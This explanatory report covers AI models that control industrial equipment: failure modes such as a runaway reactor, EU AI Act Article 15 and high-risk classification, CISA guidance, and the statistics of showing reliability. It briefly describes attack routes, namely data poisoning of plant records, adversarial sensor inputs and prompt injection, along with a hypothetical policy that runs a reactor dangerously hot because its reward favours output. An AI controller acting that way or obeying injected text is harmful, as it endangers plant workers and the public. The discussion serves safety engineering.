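# Designing AI systems that control physical equipment so that no single controller can cause physical harm

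## How can one controller cause physical harm?

A control system keeps a physical process, such as heating a building or refining oil, within the limits its owners want. Engineers wrote the rules of most such systems by hand, but some plants now also give part of the work to AI models, programs that learned their behaviour from data or simulation. A few of these models move valves with no person in between. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a failed model at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which may leave homes without power or water. In a plant full of hot or poisonous material, a failure can injure people.

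Operational technology is the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries, gives advice on adding AI to these systems. It always uses "safety" to mean physical safety and "security" to mean the protection of information and computer systems. The distinction is useful because a plant with secure computers can still be physically unsafe, and one with insecure computers can run safely for a while.

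### The control loop

Automatic control works in a loop. A sensor measures something about the process, such as the temperature in a tank. The controller, meaning whatever decides the commands, compares the reading with a target (the setpoint) and sends a command to an actuator. An actuator is a device that acts on the physical world, such as a valve, motor or heater. It carries out the command, the tank warms or cools, and the sensor measures again.

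The standard conventional controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral, derivative. If e is the gap between the setpoint and the reading, its command u is

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

so it responds to the present gap, to the gap accumulated so far and to the speed at which the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants for each loop. According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, PID control copes badly with several disturbances at once or with frequent changes of target, and operators then have to take over by hand. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and passes setpoints to the PID loops.

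A controller responds to readings, which may differ from the actual state of the process. If a temperature reading is ten degrees low, the controller will heat the tank ten degrees too far. It also acts repeatedly, so a small bias can push the process far off target before anyone looks at the screen.

### Where an AI enters the loop

In Yokogawa's classification, an AI can suggest setpoints to an operator, enter setpoints into conventional controllers, or set the valve openings itself.

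In November 2026, Evonik, a German chemical company, described software that advises its plant operators. At its Oxeno sites in Marl and Antwerp, engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. A dashboard now shows operators which operating point would meet the product specification with the least energy, and the operators decide whether to use it. Steam consumption fell by about six percent in the first applications. The software can affect a valve only through an operator, but this offers less protection if the operator has stopped questioning its advice.

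The best-documented recent case of an AI that sets targets is at a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI that runs the factory's high-temperature heating network. The AI was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Every three minutes it chooses one of three settings for each of four machines: two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. This gives it at most 81 possible commands. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators, operates the pumps and valves and handles low-level temperature control, not the AI. In production mode, if the temperature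 in the middle of a buffer tank leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C, the old rule-based control takes over until the temperature returns to that range. The AI ran the network stably but performed markedly worse than it had in simulation.

Some building cooling systems work the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials from 2022 in which an AI recommended setpoints for the chillers of two commercial buildings and ordinary controllers tracked them. The AI handed control back when it had no safe action left.

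It is less common for an AI to command equipment directly. The longest-running example is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. An AI from Yokogawa now controls both valves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how engineers first trained the AI on a simulator. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI took control of the valves only after that. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has since run for more than four years. Steam use fell by about 40 percent compared with manual control.

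ENEOS left PID and APC in place wherever they already worked. Hand-written rules limit the AI's outputs, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (rules that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stay active. Operators can switch the AI off and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa sponsored the coverage, and the performance figures come from the vendor and its customer. Four uneventful years are good evidence that the AI can hold a level, but much weaker evidence about what would follow a dangerous command, because nobody has reported one.

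The practice is spreading to harsher processes. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, again through the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. A year later the company began selling a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with AI functions as standard, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Agents from Honeywell, a competitor, are meant to handle abnormal situations on the operator's behalf, and Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. This is a bolder step than holding a level, because a wrong command can do the most harm in an abnormal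 situation.

### A reactor that can burst

Suppose an AI runs a chemical reactor. The reactor is a closed steel vessel with a stirrer, a heater and a jacket that carries cooling water. The AI controls the raw material feed, the heater and the cooling water flow. The reaction needs heat to start, then produces its own.

The danger lies in how the two heat flows grow. Many reactions roughly double in speed for every ten degrees of warming, and their heat output doubles too. The heat that leaves through the wall grows only in proportion to the difference between the contents and the water. With the heater off,

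C·dT/dt = Q(T) − k·(T − Tw)

where T is the temperature of the contents, C their heat capacity, Q the heat of reaction, Tw the temperature of the water and k a measure of how readily heat crosses the wall. Take round numbers. At 80 °C the reaction gives off 100 kilowatts, and water at 30 °C removes 100 kilowatts, so the temperature holds. At 90 °C the reaction gives off 200 kilowatts and the same cooling removes 120. At 100 °C the figures are 400 and 140. Unless something steps in, each degree of warming brings on the next one faster. Chemists call this thermal runaway. The liquid boils, the pressure climbs and the vessel can burst.

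A hazard is a potential source of harm. Here it is the hot, reactive contents, which are present during normal operation. A safe state is a condition in which the equipment does not endanger people. For this reactor, that means the feed is shut, the heater is off and the cooling runs at full flow until the contents are cold. Cutting all power would not make the reactor safe, because it would also stop the cooling pump.

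The AI can cause a runaway reaction by getting an estimate wrong, even when every part of the plant is working. It most needs to know how much unreacted material is in the vessel, but no sensor measures that directly. If the contents are a little too cool, the feed reacts slowly and accumulates. An AI that takes the low heat output as a sign that there is room for more will keep feeding, and when the vessel warms, the accumulated material reacts all at once. Unmeasured quantities like this are common. Lademann and colleagues report that nobody can accurately determine how much heat a store in the Darmstadt network holds, because the water settles in layers and each store has only three temperature sensors. Most factories have fewer instruments than the Darmstadt network.

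Hardware and software faults are the more familiar cause of harm. For example, the cooling valve may stick half shut, or the AI's computer may freeze while its last command, "feed open", is still in effect. A correct command can also come too late. CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict timing that some equipment needs, and in a runaway, a correct command does very little good after the turning point.

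A controller can also meet conditions that its training never included, such as a catalyst from a new supplier or a heatwave that warms the cooling water. Evonik notes that past operating data cover only a fraction of a plant's possible states, which is why its engineers turned to simulation. However, a simulator contains only what its builders knew to include. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that learned cooling controllers have degraded in service as conditions changed. By contrast, Yokogawa (2023) reports that the ENEOS model kept working through seasonal swings of about 40 °C and stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, adds that a refined version of the model took over after a shutdown in April 2022, so it is hard to tell how much change any one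 version had to handle.

An AI may also competently pursue a badly specified goal. Suppose that the reactor's reward counts product per hour and subtracts the cost of energy. Hotter contents react faster, and pumping cooling water uses energy. Unless the reward also accounts for how close the reactor is to runaway, the best-scoring policy may be to run it hot with reduced cooling. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the ENEOS algorithm with Yokogawa, said in Yokogawa's announcement that "the key to reinforcement learning is how the reward function is designed". Lademann and colleagues note that security of supply and wear on machines have no direct price, so whoever designs the reward has to judge how much weight to give them relative to the gas bill.

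Finally, an attacker can take over. The attacker may falsify the temperature readings, tamper with the model, or send commands that appear to come from it. If the AI includes a language model, hostile instructions hidden in text it processes may be enough (prompt injection). Unlike the other routes to harm, an attack happens at a time someone chooses. A stuck valve and a disabled sensor rarely coincide by accident, but an attacker can cause both on the hottest day of the year. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) reports that hostile groups have begun to map industrial control loops, collecting configuration files and alarm data to learn how to disrupt a process. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security, and so has a commercial interest in such warnings.

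### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity cover most of the protection a controller itself can offer, and all three terms also have a legal meaning in Europe. Accuracy is how close the controller's estimates and outputs are to the correct ones in the conditions it was designed for. Robustness is the ability to keep working acceptably when parts fail or conditions change, including in situations absent from training. Cybersecurity is resistance to deliberate attempts to alter or disable the system.

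A badly specified goal is not clearly a failure of accuracy, fault tolerance or security. An AI could estimate the temperature to a tenth of a degree, survive the loss of a sensor, keep every intruder out, and still run the reactor too hot because its reward is higher when it does. Broadening "accuracy" to include agreement with what the plant's owners really wanted would not help, because someone would still have to write down what they wanted, which is the step that went wrong.

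### What counts as a single controller

A single controller is one whose commands alone can bring about a result, with no other party or device able to stop it. A controller may therefore be a single controller for one result but not for another. At Yokkaichi, the AI can probably spoil some butadiene by itself, but the limits, the interlocks and the operators stand between it and an accident. In the reactor, an AI that commands feed, heat and cooling is a single controller for a burst vessel if nothing else can prevent the burst. It is no longer one if a separate temperature switch, whose setting the AI cannot change, shuts the feed, turns off the heater and opens the cooling in time.

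Counting machines is a poor way to find single controllers. Twenty reactors may each have their own computer, but if all the computers run copies of one model, they share its mistakes and count as one controller. An operator account that can move every valve and raise every alarm limit is also a single controller, and anyone with the password can use it. The least visible case is a manufacturer's update server. The manufacturer may have sold thousands of heat pumps or batteries, each with its own control program, but a server that can replace all those programs overnight has more authority, meaning a wider range of possible physical effects, than any of the devices.

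An operator who approves each of an AI's recommendations is an independent check only if she can recognise a bad one and feels free to refuse it. CISA cautions that operators who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need for this, and that when an AI acts directly on the equipment, trouble can escalate before operators notice. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators were able to stop the AI but were unsure whether they were allowed to. According to Yokogawa, they telephoned a colleague several times to ask, because the AI was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

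Designers aim to ensure that no single failure or compromise, whether of a model, a sensor, an account or a server, is enough to injure someone. This is more achievable than building a controller that never errs, although two protections could still fail together. Designers work towards it by keeping safety functions separate from the AI, limiting each controller's authority, checking commands before they reach the equipment, preparing fallbacks, defending the system against attack and calculating how often all these protections could fail at once.

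## What do laws and official guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the main law that sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in AI. It bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies or bodies that develop an AI system and sell it, or put it into use, under their own name. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The rules that matter most for physical equipment do not apply yet.

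### Article 15

Article 15 contains the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces its five paragraphs.

The first paragraph requires providers to design a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of all three qualities and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but it gives no figures. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare the Article with research on machine learning and find that the Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". They suggest that consistency could be measured by how much a model's accuracy varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable and the Act sets no limit on it.

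The second paragraph requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The third requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the metric, and a poor choice can hide a danger. Suppose the reactor AI estimates the temperature to within 0.1 °C on 364 days of the year and is 15 °C too low on the other. Its average error of about 0.14 °C would look excellent in the instructions, yet the vessel could burst on the bad day. The plant's owner would learn more from the largest error, and more still from the error in the AI's estimate of unreacted material. Nolte and colleagues point out that the choice of metric also affects robustness, because researchers usually measure robustness as the accuracy a model loses when someone disturbs its data.

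The fourth paragraph, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and providers must take both technical and organisational measures. This sounds stricter than the "appropriate level" required by the first paragraph. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the first paragraph as a general principle and the fourth as what that principle means for robustness. The requirement still has limits, because the Act elsewhere takes account of a system's purpose and the state of the art, and accepts that some risk will remain.

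Under the same paragraph, robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, meaning duplicate or reserve arrangements, including backup and fail-safe plans. In the reactor, these could be a second thermometer, a spare computer, or a plan for returning control to ordinary PID loops. The wording makes these measures optional. Article 15 also does not require a provider to fit a separate device that could stop the AI, so an AI could comply with it and still be able to burst the vessel on its own.

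The paragraph ends with a rule on feedback loops, which covers systems that keep learning in service from data that their own outputs have shaped. This is narrower than the engineering sense of the term, in which every controller is part of a feedback loop because its commands change the next readings. If the reactor AI has learned to stay below 85 °C, for example, it collects almost no data above that temperature, so its estimates become least reliable where a runaway begins. Providers must reduce the risk of such biased outputs as far as possible. Nolte and colleagues add that a model that has stopped learning can also be affected, because its outputs may change the conditions it works in. They argue that the general duty of accuracy then applies.

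The fifth paragraph deals with attackers, meaning unauthorised outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how the system behaves. It names several kinds of attack:

- Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, for example by altering old plant records so that the AI learns to treat 100 °C as harmless.
- Model poisoning is tampering with a ready-made component on which the provider builds.
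- Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has crafted to make the model err, such as a pattern of small changes to sensor readings.
- Confidentiality attacks extract the model or its training data.

The list also includes "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. It could refer to ordinary coding mistakes or to any property that an attacker can exploit. Nolte and colleagues favour the second reading. They also propose testing whether a weakness is specific to AI by replacing the model with hand-written rules and seeing whether the weakness disappears. A weakness to poisoned data would disappear, but an attacker could still use a stolen operator password.

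They read the Act as slightly more lenient about attacks than about faults. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because a provider has less control over what outsiders do. This is a reasonable way to divide blame but less reasonable as a safety target, because a burst pressure vessel injures people just as badly when an attacker caused it.

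Another difficulty is that the Act applies to whole AI systems, while most of the research concerns models alone. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. But a control system can fail even when each part passes its assessment. The reactor's thermometer may be accurate and its AI model sound, but if the network delivers readings a minute late, the AI will respond to the temperature from a minute ago.

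Article 9 also requires providers to manage risk continuously and reduce any remaining risk to an acceptable level. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it.

### When an AI that controls equipment is high-risk

Article 15 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as one. Under Article 6(1), it qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale. The laws in Annex I cover lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and vehicles, among other things. Under Article 6(2), an AI system qualifies if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components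 in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system that controls a town's heating network could fall under Annex III, but one that controls a chemical reactor would have to qualify through the product laws.

Much therefore depends on the term "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. It also qualifies, whatever that purpose is, if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

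The same regulation added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which concern safety components. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of automation, performance optimisation, convenience and similar functions. Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. An optimiser that could injure someone by failing therefore remains a safety component, as it was under the old definition. The clearest change may concern property. Because paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety, an optimiser that could wreck a machine but never hurt a person no longer appears to count as a safety component.

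The European Commission published draft guidance on these questions, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in May, before the amendments were final. The general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Businesses had until 23 July to comment, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

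In its draft, the European Commission applies the failure test to an AI that makes household gas appliances burn more efficiently. Although efficiency is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure of the AI could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. An AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

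If the reactor AI's provider sells it to raise output and save energy, it has no safety function. If the provider's brochure also promises that the AI will prevent runaway reactions, it probably has one, because promotional material is part of the evidence for a system's purpose. One of the draft's examples of a safety function is an AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. Even without such a promise, and despite the exclusion for optimisation, paragraph 1b makes the AI a safety component if nothing else can prevent a burst, because it commands the feed, the heater and the cooling, and its failure would endanger people.

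It is less clear whether a badly specified goal counts as a "failure or malfunctioning" under the test. An AI that runs the vessel too hot because its reward favours heat is working as designed. However, the Commission's draft counts incorrect outputs, drift, late responses and programming errors as failures, and a court could treat a dangerous command as an incorrect output whatever its cause. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a provider could escape the rules if its mistake was in the reward instead of the code.

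The remaining condition is third-party assessment, which EU law requires for most pressure vessels that hold large amounts of dangerous fluid. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards, and the Commission's draft treats many of those products as meeting the condition too. A briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), calls this a broad reading that would cover more products than businesses had assumed. Under the amended Act, however, high-risk status alone does not require a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor.

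An AI that controls a chemical plant may also fall outside Article 6(1) if it belongs to the installation as a whole and not to a particular vessel. The directive on pressure equipment covers vessels, and assemblies that a manufacturer sells as a unit, but not an installation that a plant's owner puts together on its own site and under its own responsibility. Under the draft, an AI supplied as an add-on or a remote service can still be high-risk, but only if it is meant to be part of a regulated product. The classification could therefore apply least clearly to the largest plants.

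### Could an independent trip change the class?

A trip is a device that shuts a process down when a reading crosses a limit. The reactor's separate temperature switch would be one. Suppose the switch has its own thermometer and valves. If the AI overheats the vessel, the switch shuts the reactor down and the plant loses only a batch. The provider could then argue that a failure of the AI would not endanger anyone.

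Neither the Act nor the draft guidelines directly address whether a provider may count protections outside the AI, but parts of the draft suggest that a provider may. The gas appliance qualifies only if the product "is designed in a way" that lets a failure of the AI cause harm. For the failure test, the European Commission names system architecture and the effects of failures as the key evidence, and it requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger.

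Other parts of the draft support the opposite conclusion. It defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and gives the example of an AI that causes a product to enter an unsafe state. A trip can also fail. If the AI overheats the vessel once in ten years, and the trip fails once in every hundred times it has to act, the vessel will burst on average once in a thousand years. That is rare, but the AI still creates the risk. The draft's example of lane assistance in cars also counts against the provider. The driver can use the steering wheel to resist an unexpected turn, yet the Commission lists the system among those that may be safety components.

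A provider can reasonably argue that its AI is not high-risk if a reliable trip covers every dangerous command the AI could give, but it should not rely on this argument without legal advice. The argument fails if the AI can change the trip's settings, or if both depend on the same thermometer. The argument is also harder to make for an AI sold to many plants, because the provider may not know which of them have a trip. The provider could make a trip a condition of use in its instructions, but under the draft, foreseeable use also matters. If the trip itself ran on an AI model, that model would also be a safety component, because it would have a safety function.

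If the argument succeeded, Article 15 would no longer apply to the AI. But the plant's safety would then depend on the trip, a simpler device that engineers know how to test and that older safety law already covers.

The guidelines may apply to more than individual products. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers interconnected AI systems and agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company could not easily avoid the rules by splitting control of the reactor among several small programs.

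### The delay and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were to begin applying in August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which includes the reactor AI.

Late standards were a large part of the reason for the postponement. EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that products that follow it comply with the law. Standards would therefore define what phrases such as "appropriate level" mean in practice. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their joint committee has been drafting one standard on accuracy and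 robustness (prEN 18229-2) and another on cybersecurity (prEN 18282). In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still cited late standards as a reason for the postponement.

The shortage also prevents manufacturers from using self-assessment, an easier route to compliance. A manufacturer that would normally assess its own product may do so for a high-risk AI only if it applies official standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, that cover all the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. The Parliament and Council acknowledge that the national authorities and assessment arrangements were also late.

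The main argument for waiting is that if the rules had applied in 2026, each provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and then defend its guess to an authority that might not yet exist. Different countries might have interpreted the word differently. Spending money on paperwork for a provisional interpretation would not have made any reactor safer.

In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. For physical equipment, the best argument for doing so is that AI already controls valves in working plants. Engineers can also carry out some of the duties without a new standard, for example by installing a backup controller or recording a model's largest error.

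Systems already on the market when the delay ends will remain exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The Parliament and Council explain that if a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then, it may go on selling identical units. A reactor AI launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting Article 15. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change, which could matter a great deal because plants do retrain their models, as with the refined version at Yokkaichi.

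During the delay, the laws on pressure vessels, lifts and machines still apply to equipment that can injure people, so a manufacturer cannot sell a dangerous boiler just because an AI runs it. Only the duties specific to AI are postponed, such as declaring accuracy and defending against poisoned data. The delay is therefore easier to justify for an AI running a reactor with a good trip system than for an AI on which safety directly depends.

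Article 15 may also apply only in part. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where requirements in Articles 9 to 15 can be limited because a product law already provides equivalent protection. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must also publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on applying the AI Act alongside product law.

### Machinery

The amendments treat machines differently from pressure vessels. Lawmakers moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which most of the AI Act does not directly apply. Article 6 still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but the requirements for those systems will come from the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230.

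The European Parliament and Council justified the move by citing the possible overlap between the two laws, the specific nature of the machinery sector and the need for simpler rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers the Parliament and Council have given it. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

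The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closer to addressing single controllers than Article 15 does. Manufacturers must design control systems so that hardware or software faults and errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. The systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create such situations. Because these rules concern the outcome and not just the quality of the controller, a robot manufacturer cannot meet them by showing that its AI is usually right.

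Other provisions cover machines that learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-learning control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. In the reactor example, the first rule would forbid an AI from raising its own trip temperature.

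The regulation also has a section on "corruption", which here means accidental or deliberate alteration. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify and protect the software and data that are critical to safety. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software. This evidence helps investigators after an attack but does not prevent one.

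### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for connected hardware and software, such as access control, security updates and the handling of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Most of its duties are due to take effect in December 2027, some months before Article 15 applies to the reactor AI. The European Commission has issued practical advice for manufacturers, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

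A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule was already in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Parliament and Council repeated it in a new paragraph in Article 42 of the AI Act to make it more visible.

The shortcut applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's formal declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. This condition matters because ordinary software security does not address every attack on a model. The reactor AI's computer could have strong passwords and up-to-date software even if the AI had been trained on poisoned data. The shortcut also doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so a secure AI must still meet the rest of Article 15.

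### The December 2025 guidance

Official advice on AI in operational technology goes further than the law in some respects. The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies issued on 3 December 2025 is voluntary. It is written for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, whereas Article 15 applies to providers, and much of it concerns decisions that only those owners and operators can make.

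The agencies advise owners to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before they choose AI, which is newer and more complex. Owners who do choose AI should limit its active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They should also set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance thus recommends a backup plan, which Article 15 only allows.

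The agencies are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because they are unreliable. A language model can produce a plausible but false answer, and it may respond differently to the same input because its designers usually build in some randomness. The guidance places such models mainly in business networks, working on data exported from the plant, and places predictive models closer to the equipment.

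Language models have improved since the agencies wrote this, so the argument that they are unreliable may weaken with time. The guidance also raises concerns that would remain even if a model made few mistakes. The model's reasoning is hard to audit, it may respond too slowly, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it through its input. A safety decision for the reactor, such as whether to shut the feed at 95 °C, is also simple enough for a temperature switch, so using a language model would add ways to fail with little benefit.

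The agencies advise owners who are buying a product to require details of any AI in it, including where its model runs. Vendors that find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell their customers. Owners should ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection, and should keep control over when its AI features are on. These questions are useful to ask the seller of a reactor AI because a plant needs to know about a component to plan for its failure.

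Testing should begin away from the plant, then move to realistic equipment that is not in production, and only then to the live process. The ENEOS engineers followed a similar sequence at Yokkaichi. The agencies also advise owners to update their existing safety procedures to cover the AI's possible failures and ways to bypass or replace it. They recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its commands from those of a person or another machine.

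The guidance sets no required failure rate and provides no test for whether a human in the loop can stop a bad command in time. The agencies say that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

### Binding rules outside the EU

Elsewhere, the binding rules for dangerous plants mostly predate modern AI and apply to it as to any other controller. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rules cover sites that hold more than set quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. Employers at these sites must analyse the hazards of each process and review changes to its technology before making them. Replacing a PID control loop with an AI would ordinarily require such a review. In Britain, operators of major hazard sites must take all measures necessary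 to prevent major accidents.

Rules of this kind cover the whole plant, including the trip, the operators and the AI. But they have no equivalent of Article 15's duties on declared accuracy or poisoned data, so the plant's engineers have to know to consider these issues themselves. The engineers may also have trouble proving compliance, because regulators can require a record of how a decision was made, and CISA warns that a robust audit trail may be hard to produce for an AI.

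## How accurate and robust can an AI controller be shown to be?

The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* says the "accuracy" that Article 15 obliges providers to declare is a set of quality measures, not just the percentage of correct answers. For a controller, that percentage can be as misleading as an average error.

### Why a high average is not enough

Suppose the reactor AI sends a command ten times a second and 99.99 percent of its commands are right. It sends 36,000 commands an hour, so it makes 3.6 errors an hour, or one about every 17 minutes. In general, if each decision has a chance p of being wrong and the controller makes K decisions an hour, the chance of at least one error in t hours is

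1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

For the reactor AI, this comes to 97 percent in the first hour.

Most of these errors might do no harm. Closing the feed needlessly loses a little product, while opening it when unreacted material has built up can start a runaway reaction, yet both count as one mistake in the accuracy percentage. A wrong command that lasts a tenth of a second hardly affects a vessel that takes minutes to warm. But successive readings are nearly identical, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. An AI that is 99.99 percent accurate over a year would be wrong for 53 minutes straight if all its errors came in a row.

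Errors tend to cluster in conditions that are rare in training. Waymo found this with its driverless taxis on freeways. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents involving closed construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars entered the same closure on 5 November 2026, and that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later. Nobody was hurt. The recall that followed covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

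### Safety integrity levels

Safety engineers set limits on dangerous failures rather than on average error. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Some functions, like the reactor's separate temperature switch, act only on demand, about once a year or less. For these, the level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions that work continuously or often, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

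| Level | On demand: probability of failure | Failure-free tests needed | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

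The testing columns list how much testing is needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a function meets the least strict figure in its band. An AI that only optimises production has no SIL. But if nothing else prevents a burst, the AI is in effect performing a continuous safety function, and the right-hand side of the table applies to it.

The testing figures follow from a short calculation. If dangerous failures arrive at random at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−pt). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester has to run the system for so long that one as bad as p would get through without a failure only one time in twenty:

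e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller's failure rate is below p per hour takes about 3/p hours of operation without a failure. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. If one failure occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p hours.

The AI at Yokkaichi has run for about four years, or 35,000 hours. If it has never given a dangerous command in that time, the calculation supports a claim of fewer than one such command every 16 months or so. SIL 1 requires a rate nearly nine times lower. Even this claim assumes that the plant used the same version of the AI throughout, which it did not.

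### The classic results

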